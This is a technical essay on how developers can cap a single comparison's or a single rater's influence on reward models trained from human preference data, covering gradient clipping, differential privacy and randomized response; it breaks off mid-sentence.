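# Limiting Each Label or Limiting Each Rater: Contribution Caps in Preference Data

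## Preference data and the two ways to limit a rater's influence

Developers of chatbots and similar AI systems use human judgement to teach a model which answers people want. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people called raters compare pairs of the model's outputs. A second model learns from their choices to score outputs, and the developer then trains the first model to produce outputs that score highly. Raters may be paid annotators, volunteers or ordinary users of a product. A few raters often supply most of the comparisons, so their particular tastes, carelessness or bad faith can affect the finished system.

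A developer can limit a rater's influence in two ways. A per-example bound limits how far any one comparison can move the trained model, and a per-rater bound limits how far all of one person's comparisons together can move it. Both use the same few mathematical tools, but they differ once a person gives more than one label.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

A comparison consists of a prompt, two responses and a label that records which response the rater preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, includes an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of several language models. The prompt is a question about who the South African president is. One response names Jacob Zuma. The rater preferred the other, which names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking the latest sources.

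The developer usually puts all raters' comparisons into one pooled dataset, counts every comparison equally and ignores who made it. The model that learns from this dataset, the reward model, gives each response a number, its score. To connect scores with labels, most developers assume the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, in which the chance that a rater prefers response 1 to response 0 depends only on the difference between the two scores:

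P(1 preferred to 0) = σ(r₁ − r₀), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Adding 10 to every score would not change these predictions, so comparisons can only determine the differences between scores, as Liu and colleagues point out.

The mathematics is simplest when the score is a weighted sum of features. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, write φ for the list of numbers that describes a response to a prompt (the internal representation of a pretrained language model, for instance) and θ for the weights. Let x = φ₁ − φ₀ be the difference between the features of the two responses, and let the label y be 1 if the rater preferred response 1 and 0 otherwise. The predicted probability of the label 1 is then p = σ(x·θ), and the loss for one comparison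 is

ℓ(θ) = −[ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

This loss is small when the model gave a high probability to the label the rater chose. Fitting the reward model means finding the weights that minimise the sum of these losses over the pooled dataset. This is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences.

Training lowers the loss step by step, and at each step the gradient of the loss fixes the direction of the change. For one comparison the gradient is

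∇ℓ(θ) = (p − y) x

The factor p − y is the prediction error. If the model put 90% on response 1, the error is −0.1 when the rater agrees and 0.9 when the rater disagrees, so a disagreement moves the weights nine times as far. The factor x determines which weights move. When two responses differ only in length, only the weight on length changes, and when their features are identical, x is zero and the comparison has no effect. The gradient has the same structure for a full neural network. *PILAF* (2025), a paper on which comparisons to collect, derives a gradient in which a gap between two probabilities multiplies the difference between the gradients of the two scores.

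Since p − y lies between −1 and 1, the gradient of one comparison cannot be longer than x. Chowdhury and colleagues assume that no feature vector is longer than a constant L, so each comparison's gradient is at most 2L long. A linear model with bounded features therefore limits the influence of each comparison even if the developer does nothing. It sets no fixed limit on a rater's total influence, which can grow with every comparison and reach 800L after 400 of them.

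### One hundred raters, ten thousand comparisons

An invented dataset of 10,000 comparisons from 100 raters illustrates the difference. Twenty prolific raters gave 400 comparisons each (8,000 in all), and 80 ordinary raters gave 25 each (2,000 in all). Each prolific rater therefore contributed 4% of the data, and each ordinary rater contributed 0.25%.

The effective number of raters measures this concentration. It is one divided by the sum of the squared shares of labels. Here 20 raters each supply 4% of the labels and 80 each supply 0.25%, so the sum is 20 × 0.04² + 80 × 0.0025² = 0.0325, and the effective number is about 31. If all the raters contributed equally, it would be 100. If each rater has a fixed opinion, independent of everyone else's, the average over the pooled labels varies with who takes part as much as an average over 31 raters with equal counts. The 20 prolific raters alone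 would give an effective number of 20, so the other 80 add only about 11.

Now suppose that every comparison sets a response in style A against one in style B, that the 20 prolific raters always prefer A, and that the 80 ordinary raters always prefer B. Then 80% of the pooled labels favour A, although 80% of the raters prefer B. The model needs one weight, the lead of A over B. The loss is smallest when the predicted probability that A is preferred equals 0.8, so the fitted lead is ln 4, or about 1.39. If each rater had counted once, the fitted lead would have been about −1.39.

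*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) is a survey that applies voting theory to RLHF. It defines the target of reward learning as the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers one response to another. It shows that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, the fitted model ranks responses by how often each beats a randomly drawn rival, which voting theorists call the Borda rule. Here "how often" refers to a share of people, whereas a pooled dataset gives a share of comparisons. The two agree only if the number of labels a person gives is unrelated to their preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes more generally that pooling many evaluators does not recover a neutral human preference, because the result also depends on the sampling scheme.

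Later training can magnify the error. In the idealised solution that Halpern and colleagues give, the tuned model's probability of producing a response is proportional to the original probability times e^(βr), where r is the score and β sets how hard the developer optimises. If the original model used both styles equally often, β = 1 would yield four responses in style A for every one in style B. At β = 5 the ratio would be 4⁵, or 1,024 to one.

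Whether pooling is a mistake depends on why raters disagree. If raters are interchangeable and their labels are noisy readings of one truth, a prolific rater supplies more evidence, and discarding any of it is wasteful. This describes the question about the South African president fairly well, but not preferences for long or short answers, where the minority isn't wrong. The invented dataset is also extreme, since each rater is always consistent and the number of labels a rater gives perfectly predicts their opinion, so it should be read as a worst case.

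### Measuring influence

A rater's influence is the change in the fitted model when the developer removes or alters that rater's data and refits the model. A single comparison's influence is the change when the developer removes or alters only that comparison. Both are easy to compute exactly in the invented dataset, where the fitted lead of A is 1.386 before any data is changed.

| Change to the dataset | Labels for A | Labels for B | Shift in the lead of A |
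|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one A comparison | 7,999 | 2,000 | −0.0001 |
| Reverse one A comparison | 7,999 | 2,001 | −0.0006 |
| Remove one ordinary rater | 8,000 | 1,975 | +0.013 |
| Ordinary rater reverses all 25 labels | 8,025 | 1,975 | +0.016 |
| Remove one prolific rater | 7,600 | 2,000 | −0.051 |
| Prolific rater reverses all 400 labels | 7,600 | 2,400 | −0.234 |

The prolific rater has 16 times the data of an ordinary one, but removing the prolific rater moves the model only about four times as far, because the model already predicts the prolific rater's labels well. At the fitted model p is 0.8, so each label for A contributes an error of only 0.2 to the gradient, while each label for B contributes 0.8. Reversing a label changes its error by 1 whichever way it pointed, so when labels are reversed instead of removed, the ratio between the two raters rises to about 15. An analysis of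 deliberate misreporting should therefore consider altered labels as well as withdrawn ones.

Refitting a large model after each removal takes too much compute, so researchers estimate influence instead. The estimate, called the influence function, multiplies the gradient of the data in question by the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix that measures how sharply the total loss curves around its minimum. Removing one prolific rater removes 400 gradients of −0.2, which sum to −80. The curvature is 10,000 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 1,600, so the estimated shift is −0.050, compared with a true shift of −0.051.

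Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, estimated the influence of single labels on reward models built on an 8-billion-parameter language model. They reversed 6.56% of the labels in a set of 15,000 comparisons to favour long responses, and the influence estimates identified the reversed labels better than several other detectors did. In the original data, human annotators judged 47 of 100 flagged comparisons to be mislabelled.

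The effect of removing a whole group of data is harder to estimate, since the estimate is only reliable for small changes. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, removed groups of between 0.25% and 25% of the training data from logistic regressions on five datasets. Estimated and true effects ranked the groups almost identically (rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99), though the estimates were mostly too small. They then grouped the examples in MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, by the crowdworker who wrote them. The number of examples a worker had written did not predict that worker's influence on test performance, and workers whose examples improved performance on some genres of text lowered it on others. These were simple models and the workers wrote examples instead of comparing responses, but the finding suggests that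 the number of labels a rater gives may be a poor measure of that rater's influence.

A small share of the data can also change a ranking. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, studied Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks language models with a Bradley-Terry fit to visitors' votes. Removing 0.003% of the votes changed which model ranked first. The researchers searched for the votes whose removal would change the ranking most, so the result shows how much a few selected votes can matter, not how much influence a typical rater has.

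### Limits on one comparison and limits on one rater

The commonest tool for limiting influence during training is gradient clipping. The developer chooses a maximum length C and shrinks any gradient g that exceeds it:

clipped g = g / max(1, ‖g‖ / C)

With C = 0.5, clipping shortens a gradient of length 0.8 to 0.5 without changing its direction, and leaves a gradient of length 0.2 as it was.

The result depends on whether the developer clips the gradient of each comparison or the sum of each rater's gradients. At the start of training on the invented dataset, the lead of A is zero and every prediction is 50%, so each comparison has a gradient of length 0.5. Clipping each comparison at C = 0.5 therefore changes nothing. A prolific rater's gradients still sum to 200 in favour of A and an ordinary rater's to 12.5 in favour of B, and the first step goes towards A by 4,000 to 1,000. If the developer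 instead adds up each rater's gradients and clips the sum at 0.5, each rater contributes at most 0.5, and the first step goes towards B by 40 to 10.

Clipping limits what a contribution can add at one step, but it proves nothing by itself about the finished model. For a proof, developers add random noise to the clipped gradients and appeal to differential privacy (DP). Because of the noise, training twice on the same data gives two different models, so the outcome is a probability distribution over models. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, state the standard definition. A randomised algorithm M satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for any two neighbouring datasets D and D′ and any set S of possible outputs,

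Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

S can be any event, for example that the trained model favours style A. The guarantee limits how much more likely that event can be under one dataset than under its neighbour. At ε = 1 the factor e^ε is about 2.7, which is a meaningful limit, but at ε = 8 it is almost 3,000. The term δ adds a small allowance to this limit, and experimenters typically set it to about one in 100,000.

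The inequality contains no reference to people or to comparisons. They enter only through the word "neighbouring". Chua and colleagues give the two readings:

- At example level, two datasets are neighbours if one results from adding or removing a single record. In the invented dataset, the 10,000 comparisons have neighbours with 9,999.
- At user level ("user" is the privacy literature's word for the person who contributes data, here the rater), they are neighbours if one results from adding or removing everything a single person contributed. The 10,000 comparisons then have neighbours with 9,975 or with 9,600.

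Some authors protect only the labels because they consider the prompts and responses public. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, define user-level DP and user-level label DP with the same inequality. Under user-level DP, neighbouring datasets differ in one person's whole contribution, while under user-level label DP they differ only in that person's labels. The paper also treats the example-level guarantee as the special case in which each person gives a single comparison.

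A privacy guarantee can be defined for replacing a rater's data or for removing it, and the values of ε and δ under the two definitions are not interchangeable. Replacing a rater's data amounts to one removal and one addition, so a guarantee of ε for removal implies only a guarantee of 2ε for replacement, with a somewhat larger δ.

The definition of differential privacy covers every pair of neighbouring datasets, including pairs in which one rater's labels are lies, so a privacy guarantee also limits influence. An example-level guarantee applies directly when a rater with 400 labels changes one of them, but if the rater changes all 400, it gives only the much weaker bound from group privacy, which extends example-level guarantees to sets of examples. A user-level guarantee with the same ε and δ covers all 400 labels at once, with the same bound as for an ordinary rater's 25.

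## How much of the data comes from the most active raters

In the invented dataset, 20 raters give 80% of the labels. These proportions are based on a figure from Anthropic. Figures for other preference projects are scattered and rarely measure the same thing.

### Concentration in preference data

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected comparisons for an early assistant. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, chatted with a language model that offered two replies at every turn. They chose the better reply or, when the task was to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful one. Roughly 20 workers accounted for about 80% of the data. The researchers vetted only these most prolific workers, judging them by how sophisticated and varied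 their conversations were, and made a list of workers to keep.

The 20 workers' 80% share describes the data at the time of selection. Anthropic also hired people through Upwork, a freelancing platform, and the researchers caution that the pool changed during the project, so the 20 workers' share of the finished datasets, about 160,000 comparisons in all, may be quite different. The paper also gives 80% as the share of the datasets that came from all Mechanical Turk workers, which is a separate figure. The reward model learned from the pooled data, with each comparison weighted equally regardless of who made it.

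A companion project at Anthropic counted attacks instead of comparisons. In red teaming, people try to make a model produce harmful output so that its developers can fix the weakness. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) collected 38,961 attacks from 324 crowdworkers between November 2021 and June 2022. About 50 of the workers produced about 80% of the attacks, an average of over 600 each, while the others averaged fewer than 30.

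An attack is a whole conversation, usually of one to four turns, and the worker chose the more harmful of two replies at each turn. A worker's share of attacks is therefore close to, but not the same as, their share of comparisons. The two Anthropic figures are also not independent, because the company used red-team comparisons to train the models that Bai and colleagues describe.

Workers who contribute more data do not always contribute proportionally more information. Anthropic paid Mechanical Turk workers between $7.50 and $9.50 for every five conversations. Ganguli and colleagues found that some of them used a template, asking for an insulting term for one group after another and changing only the group and the term's first letter. The researchers attribute this to the pay, which rewards speed.

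OpenAI used a much smaller team for its InstructGPT models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the company hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and the data firm Scale AI after a screening test. They wrote example answers and ranked model outputs for about 33,000 training prompts, or about 800 per contractor if each prompt went to one person. OpenAI did limit each user ID to 200 prompts, but this applied to the customers who submitted prompts, not to the raters.

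In the same project, contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time, and one ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons. When the researchers shuffled these comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data, because comparisons from the same ranking are strongly correlated. They fixed this by treating each ranking as one training example. A count of comparisons can therefore overstate how much a rater has contributed, whether or not that rater's tastes are typical.

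Salaried teams can be small even when they divide the work evenly. *Cheems* (2025), a guide to building Chinese reward models, describes 29 full-time annotators who each completed about 40 three-way comparisons a day. Volunteer projects have many contributors who do unequal amounts of work. OpenAssistant, an open effort to collect conversations for training chatbots, drew more than 13,500 volunteers. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) plots the distribution of contributions and reports that "a small number of power users" supplied a significant proportion of the dataset, which it names as a possible source of bias. The distribution includes prompts and replies that volunteers wrote, as well as preference labels. Volunteers earned points and leaderboard places for completing tasks, which probably encouraged the heaviest contributors.

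Outsiders can measure how much of a dataset comes from its most active raters only if it identifies who gave each label, and few public preference datasets do. The red-team release does, giving each participant an anonymous number. OpenAssistant's release merges several people's rankings into a single rank for each reply, so it does not show how each volunteer voted. MultiPref has 227 annotators and four separate labels for each of 10,461 comparisons. *ResponseRank* (2025), a study of learning from preference strength, built subsets of MultiPref by adding one annotator's comparisons after another's until it had enough. Drawing comparisons at random could have left some annotators with only one label each, too few to study their habits.

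Companies that collect labels from their own customers know how much of the data comes from the most active raters, even when the public does not. *Users as Annotators* (2025) tracks each user's choices between a stronger and a weaker model. Attentive users should prefer the stronger model more often, while careless ones may choose at random, so these choices help estimate how attentive each user is.

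If a paper reports the share of labels that came from its most active raters, that share puts an upper limit on the effective number of raters. When m people supply a share s of the labels, the effective number cannot exceed m/s², however evenly the rest of the labels are spread. For 20 people supplying 80% of the labels, the limit is 20/0.64, or about 31, which is almost exactly the effective number in the invented dataset. If a paper reports only the total number of raters, the effective number cannot exceed that total.

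| Data | Raters | Average per rater | Highest possible effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic assistant data, at selection | not stated | not stated | 31 |
| Anthropic red-team attacks | 324 | 120 attacks | 78 |
| InstructGPT rankings | about 40 | about 800 prompts | 40 |
| Cheems comparisons | 29 | 40 a day | 29 |
| MultiPref labels | 227 | 184 labels | 227 |

Splitting the labeling evenly among 29 or 40 professionals gives about as many effective raters as a large crowd in which 20 people supply most of the labels. A contribution cap would raise the effective number in the crowd but not in the team of 29, where the only way to get more opinions is to hire more people.

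### Comparison with other crowdwork

Other kinds of crowdwork are at least as concentrated. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) studied the Mechanical Turk workers who built Visual Genome, a collection of annotated images. The workers described parts of images, wrote questions with answers, or checked other people's questions and answers. The most active 20% of workers did 91.8% of the describing, 90.9% of the question writing and 88.9% of the checking. Describing was the largest task, with 5.4 million descriptions from 2,674 workers over nine months. The most active 1% of those workers did about a quarter of it, each spending the equivalent of 45 eight-hour days.

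The researchers found almost no change in these workers' accuracy, though they had expected them to tire or cut corners. Among workers who completed at least 100 tasks, average accuracy went from 97.9% to 96.6% on descriptions, from 88.4% to 87.5% on questions and from 88.1% to 89.0% on checking. The quality of a worker's first five tasks predicted the quality of their last ones with an average error of 3.4%. A separate experiment with 1,134 workers varied how strictly work was accepted. Workers did not adjust their effort to the threshold, though those who fell short of a strict one tended to leave.

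Most of these tasks have right answers, which a majority of other workers could confirm. The study is therefore good evidence that prolific workers do not become careless, but it cannot show whether their tastes are typical. A rater who is consistent over thousands of labels is also consistent in any unusual preferences, and collecting more labels from the same person will not average those out.

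*From Scarcity to Scale* (Jahani, Dawodi and Baktash, 2026) analysed the Pashto part of Common Voice, a project in which volunteers record sentences for training speech recognition. The December 2025 release had 6,654 speakers and a Gini coefficient of 0.941 over the clips that had passed review. The Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone contributes equally and approaches 1 when one person contributes everything. The invented dataset has a Gini coefficient of 0.6, which is moderate by comparison. The Pashto collection had grown from 1.5 hours of speech in June 2023 to 2,769 hours, and Jahani and colleagues credit the most active contributors with making such fast growth possible.

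### Whether concentration changes the results

Concentration distorts a pooled dataset only to the extent that prolific raters judge differently from everyone else. Suppose prolific raters prefer style A in a fraction a of their comparisons and ordinary raters in a fraction b. In the invented dataset, the pooled share for A is 0.8a + 0.2b, while an average over people is 0.2a + 0.8b, so the difference is 0.6(a − b). If the two groups' preferences differed by ten percentage points, the pooled share would shift by six. In general, the shift equals the gap in preference times the difference between the prolific group's share of labels and its share of people. That second difference is larger in the red-team pool, at 0.65, because 15% of the workers produced 80% of the attacks.

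Ganguli and colleagues checked whether their uneven pool had affected their conclusions about which models are hardest to attack. They fitted a statistical model that predicts an attack's success from the target's size and type, with a separate constant for each worker. The constant accounts for that worker's skill at provoking harm, so a skilled person with 600 attacks no longer makes the models they faced look weaker. The main results held. The paper presents this as a control for prolific workers as well as for unusually effective ones, although the model has no term for the number of attacks a worker made and accounts for prolific workers only through their constants.

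The re-analysis is reassuring about the comparison between models, which random assignment of workers to models already protected, but it is less informative about training. One of the two measures of success was a score from a reward model trained on the red team's choices. If a few prolific workers had skewed that reward model, the scores would be skewed both before and after the re-analysis. The other measure, the workers' own ratings of their success, avoids this problem but doesn't test the reward model.

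Some evidence suggests that the choice of raters changes the labels. On about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. Part of this disagreement is noise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about a user, ten of the 87 participants repeated their judgments after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Two people with identical tastes who were this inconsistent would also agree only 68% of the time. The tasks differ and 75 repeats is a small sample, but the comparison makes the 63% figure look less like a result of conflicting values. The largest of Anthropic's reward models also agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, as expected if training averaged out some of the crowdworkers' random errors.

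The strongest evidence that models learn the habits of individual contributors comes from tasks in which people wrote text. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, used three datasets of crowdworkers' writing. The five most productive writers supplied about 70% of CommonsenseQA and 53% of OpenBookQA, two sets of multiple-choice questions, but only 22% of MultiNLI, the set of sentence pairs that Koh and colleagues also used. Geva and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, on each dataset and ran three tests:

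- They gave the model each writer's identifier as an extra input. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA (a gain that could be chance) and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MultiNLI.
- They asked the model to name the writer from the text alone. It recognised the top five writers of CommonsenseQA with scores of 0.76 to 0.91 out of 1, but stayed below 0.5 for those of MultiNLI.
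- They tested the model on writers whose work it had never seen. On OpenBookQA accuracy fell by 12 to 23 points compared with a random split of the same size. On the other two datasets it fell in only about half the cases.

To test whether unfamiliar writers simply wrote harder questions, Geva and colleagues moved 10% to 30% of a prolific writer's examples into the training set while keeping its size constant. Accuracy on that writer's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, so the questions weren't inherently difficult. Accuracy hardly changed on MultiNLI, and they suggest that the dataset's size and more even distribution of writers made the model more robust. Koh and colleagues' finding about crowdworkers' influence comes from MultiNLI, the dataset where writers' individual habits mattered least.

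Preference labels reveal less about who made them than written text does, because a rater who only clicks on a response contributes no wording. But Anthropic's crowdworkers also wrote the messages to which the model replied. A reward model could in principle learn to associate a style of prompt with certain preferences, and so reproduce a prolific worker's preferences only on prompts that resemble that worker's own. Geva and colleagues recommend that different people supply the test data and the training data. OpenAI took a similar precaution with InstructGPT by hiring a second group of raters who produced no training data. Later work, including *You Are What You Annotate* (2023), represents individual annotators inside the model to improve it.

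Changing which raters are included can change the labels. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many RLHF labels do not reflect genuine preferences. They analysed PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, and looked for annotators who gave similar prompts scores at least 15 points apart. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators also gave harmfulness ratings about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half.

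Ghafouri and colleagues did not sort annotators by how much they had rated, so their result concerns inconsistent raters rather than prolific ones. Some of the reversals would also have happened if they had removed people at random, because a close vote on a small panel is easily reversed. They leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model. However, the 13-point difference shows that groups of raters can differ in a consistent direction, and concentration does damage only when they do. If a difference of that size separated the busiest 15% of a pool like Anthropic's red team from everyone else, the average over ratings would be more than 8 points away from the average over people.

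## Limiting the influence of each single label

Zhang and colleagues observe that most work on private preference learning protects single labels without accounting for who gave them. A person's protection then depends on how many labels they gave.

### The limit built into the logistic loss

The logistic loss limits the influence of one label even without clipping or noise. A comparison's gradient is (p − y)x, where p is the predicted probability, y is the label and x is the comparison's feature vector. Reversing the label changes p − y by 1, so it changes the gradient by the length of x, whatever the model predicted.

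If a rater reverses all m labels, no such limit applies to the sum of the m changes. When the comparisons differ in unrelated ways, the changes partly cancel and the sum grows roughly with the square root of m. When the rater always rewards the same feature, such as length, the changes all point in one direction and the sum grows in proportion to m. In the invented dataset, where x is always the same unit vector, an ordinary rater who reverses every label shifts the total gradient by 25, and a prolific rater who does so shifts it by 400.

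### Clipping each gradient and adding noise

A large neural network has no fixed bound on x, so developers who want a proof impose one. The standard algorithm is DP-SGD, a version of ordinary gradient training with clipping and noise. Chua and colleagues set out its steps:

1. The developer chooses ε, δ, the batch size and the number of training steps. An accounting program works out how much noise these require, as a multiple z of the clipping length C.
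2. At each step the algorithm draws a random batch of examples and computes a separate gradient for each one.
3. It shortens every gradient longer than C to length C.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation zC to every coordinate of the sum, and divides by the batch size.
5. It moves the weights by the result and draws the next batch.

Adding or removing one comparison changes the sum in step 4 by at most C, and the noise is large enough to hide a change of that size. The protected unit is one whole comparison, including the prompt and both responses.

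Clipping also changes what the model learns. It can strengthen the side with the most labels, which in the invented dataset is the side the prolific raters favour. Once the model leans towards A, the labels for B have longer gradients, so clipping shortens them. With C = 0.5 and no noise, training converges when 8,000 × (1 − p) = 2,000 × 0.5. That gives p = 0.875 and a lead for A of 1.95, compared with 1.39 without clipping.

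The noise is a bigger obstacle in practice. In *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used DP-SGD to train a language model with 3 billion parameters on Anthropic's assistant comparisons. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. Even at ε = 16, a very weak privacy guarantee, the test loss fell only from 0.693 to 0.688, while training without privacy brought it to 0.62. The private model matched people's preferences in 55% of test comparisons, and the model trained without privacy did so in 64%. Changing C from 0.1 to 100 made no clear difference.

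Jiang and colleagues attribute the failure to noise in every model parameter, since the total error grows with the square root of the number of parameters. Training also took six times as long, because the algorithm needs a separate gradient for each comparison.

### Flipping labels at random

Randomized response, which goes back to a 1965 survey technique for sensitive questions, puts the noise into the label instead of the weights. Before a label reaches the developer, software keeps it with probability q and reverses it otherwise:

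q = e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

The software leaves each label unchanged with probability q, which is 73% at ε = 1 and 52.5% at ε = 0.1. The developer is q/(1 − q) = e^ε times as likely to receive a vote for A if the rater chose A as if the rater chose B, so the method satisfies differential privacy with δ = 0. The guarantee holds however the received labels are later used, so the developer can train on them as often as needed.

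Flipping weakens every preference in the data, though. At ε = 1 the 80% share for A in the invented dataset becomes about 64%, and the fitted lead drops from 1.39 to 0.57. Chowdhury and colleagues remove this bias with a corrected loss. For a received label ỹ it is

q · ℓ(ỹ) − (1 − q) · ℓ(1 − ỹ)

where ℓ(ỹ) is the ordinary loss for the received label and ℓ(1 − ỹ) the loss for its opposite. Averaged over the random flips, the gradient of this loss is the true gradient multiplied by 2q − 1. It points in the right direction, and the developer can undo the shrinkage by dividing by 2q − 1.

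A more obvious fix is to include the flips in the Bradley-Terry-Luce model and fit it by maximum likelihood. Chowdhury and colleagues could bound the error of this method only when ε exceeds 2LB, where L limits the length of the features and B the length of the weights. At smaller ε, where privacy is stronger, the method's loss lacks the curvature that the proof needs. The bound for the corrected loss holds at every ε.

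The correction restores the average but not the precision. After the division, a received vote for A and a received vote for B lie 1/(2q − 1) apart instead of 1, which is 2.2 at ε = 1 and 20 at ε = 0.1. The same factor appears in the error bound:

error ≤ constant × (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1) × √(d/n)

Here d is the number of weights and n is the number of labels. Because the error falls with the square root of n, a developer needs about 4.7 times as many labels at ε = 1, and about 400 times as many at ε = 0.1, to match the accuracy of training on unflipped labels. Chowdhury and colleagues also prove a lower bound showing that, when features and weights are bounded, no method that randomizes labels before the developer sees them can do much better.

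Protecting the labels adds far less error if raters trust the developer with their true labels. The developer can then add one random vector to the loss and minimise the result. The extra error shrinks in proportion to 1/(εn), faster than the ordinary sampling error, which shrinks with 1/√n. In simulations with 1,000 to 10,000 synthetic comparisons, the non-private fit was the most accurate and randomized response the least, as expected. The simulations used at most ten features and no language model, so they are weak evidence of how much accuracy would be lost in practice.

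The protected unit in the paper is one label, because the paper defines two datasets as neighbours if they differ in the label of a single comparison. Its abstract, however, refers to protecting individual labelers.

Chen and Tan (2024), in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, protect the same unit by adding Gaussian noise to the rate at which one response beat another on the same prompt. Their algorithm then converts the noisy win rates into score differences and picks the best response. They find that, with enough data, the chance of a wrong pick shrinks as data accumulates at a rate of the same order as without privacy.

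This result assumes that the number of labels on each compared pair grows with the dataset. Preference datasets often have only one label per pair, or four in MultiPref, and with so few the noise would overwhelm the rate. The result also doesn't cover the protection of raters. If the dataset grows because the same raters keep labeling, the effect of the noise that protects each label shrinks toward zero, but the protection of each rater weakens.

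### Private direct preference optimization

DP-SGD failed on the 3-billion-parameter model, but Jiang and colleagues got much better results by protecting only the label. DPO scores a response as β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the original model, and uses the usual logistic loss. The gradient of the loss for one comparison is −βψv, where ψ is the probability that the model gives to the opposite of the rater's choice, and v is the gradient of the preferred response's log-probability minus the gradient of the rejected response's log-probability.

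Reversing the label changes the gradient to −β(ψ − 1)v, so the difference is exactly βv. This vector corresponds to x in the linear model. It depends only on the current weights and the texts, which Jiang and colleagues treat as public. The label affects only the coefficient of βv, which can take two values one unit apart, so noise is needed along one direction instead of billions.

Their algorithm, PrivDPO, never uses ψ itself. It uses one of two substitutes:

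- ψ + 1/(e^ε − 1), with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1)
- ψ − 1 − 1/(e^ε − 1), with probability 1/(e^ε + 1)

At ε = 1 and ψ = 0.5, these are 1.08 with probability 73% and −1.08 with probability 27%, which average 0.5. More than a quarter of the updates therefore push the model away from the rater's choice, but the average over a batch is still correct.

The two substitutes are exactly what the corrected loss of Chowdhury and colleagues produces after division by 2q − 1, so PrivDPO is in effect corrected randomized response applied to DPO. Jiang and colleagues present PrivDPO as an alternative to randomized response, but the version of randomized response in their experiments has no correction, so the comparison mostly measures the effect of the correction.

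| Model and ε | Flipping without correction | PrivDPO | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, ε = 0.5 | 58.6% | 59.4% | 64.8% |
| 3 billion parameters, ε = 1 | 60.3% | 63.6% | 64.8% |
| 32 billion parameters, ε = 0.5 | 55.5% | 65.2% | not reported |

Each percentage is the share of test comparisons from Anthropic's data in which the model favoured the response people preferred. Most results come from a single training run. Preliminary repeats varied by about one percentage point, so the small gain at ε = 0.5 on the smaller model could be due to chance.

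PrivDPO's practical advance is to multiply each comparison's loss by a random weight, which adds almost no training time because it doesn't require a separate gradient for each comparison. Developers normally prepare a model for DPO by training it on the preferred responses alone, which reveals the labels. Jiang and colleagues avoided this leak by training the model equally on both responses. They made a single pass over the data, as is common in DPO training. Each further pass with fresh random weights would add another ε to the total privacy loss.

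They also tested the protection with an attack that guesses labels from the trained model. After ordinary DPO, the attack gained 9.8 percentage points more on training comparisons than on unseen ones. After PrivDPO at ε = 0.5, the difference was 0.01 points. Both the attack and the guarantee concern one label at a time, and Jiang and colleagues leave protecting all of a person's labels to future work.

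### What remains for a whole rater

Group privacy converts a guarantee for one label into a guarantee for k labels. To get from a dataset D to a dataset D′ in which one rater has changed k labels, change them one at a time. Each change multiplies the allowed probability by e^ε and adds another δ, which the later changes multiply in turn. After k changes,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ · (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε))

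The sum in brackets is a geometric series. For the whole rater the parameters are therefore

ε′ = kε and δ′ = δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001 per label, a strong guarantee by usual standards, an ordinary rater with 25 labels gets ε′ = 2.5 and δ′ of about 0.001, which is still a meaningful guarantee. A prolific rater with 400 labels gets ε′ = 40. The factor e^40 is about 2 × 10¹⁷ and δ′ is far above 1, so every possible pair of probabilities satisfies the inequality and the rater has no guarantee. At the ε = 0.5 used in the PrivDPO experiments, a rater with only 100 labels would have ε′ = 50.

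The formula gives the worst case for any algorithm, and a particular algorithm may do better. Chua and colleagues use a tighter calculation that exists for DP-SGD. For randomized response the leak is easy to work out directly. Suppose an observer sees a rater's flipped labels and knows that the rater always prefers one style, with even odds on which. At ε = 0.1 per label, the observer guesses correctly this often:

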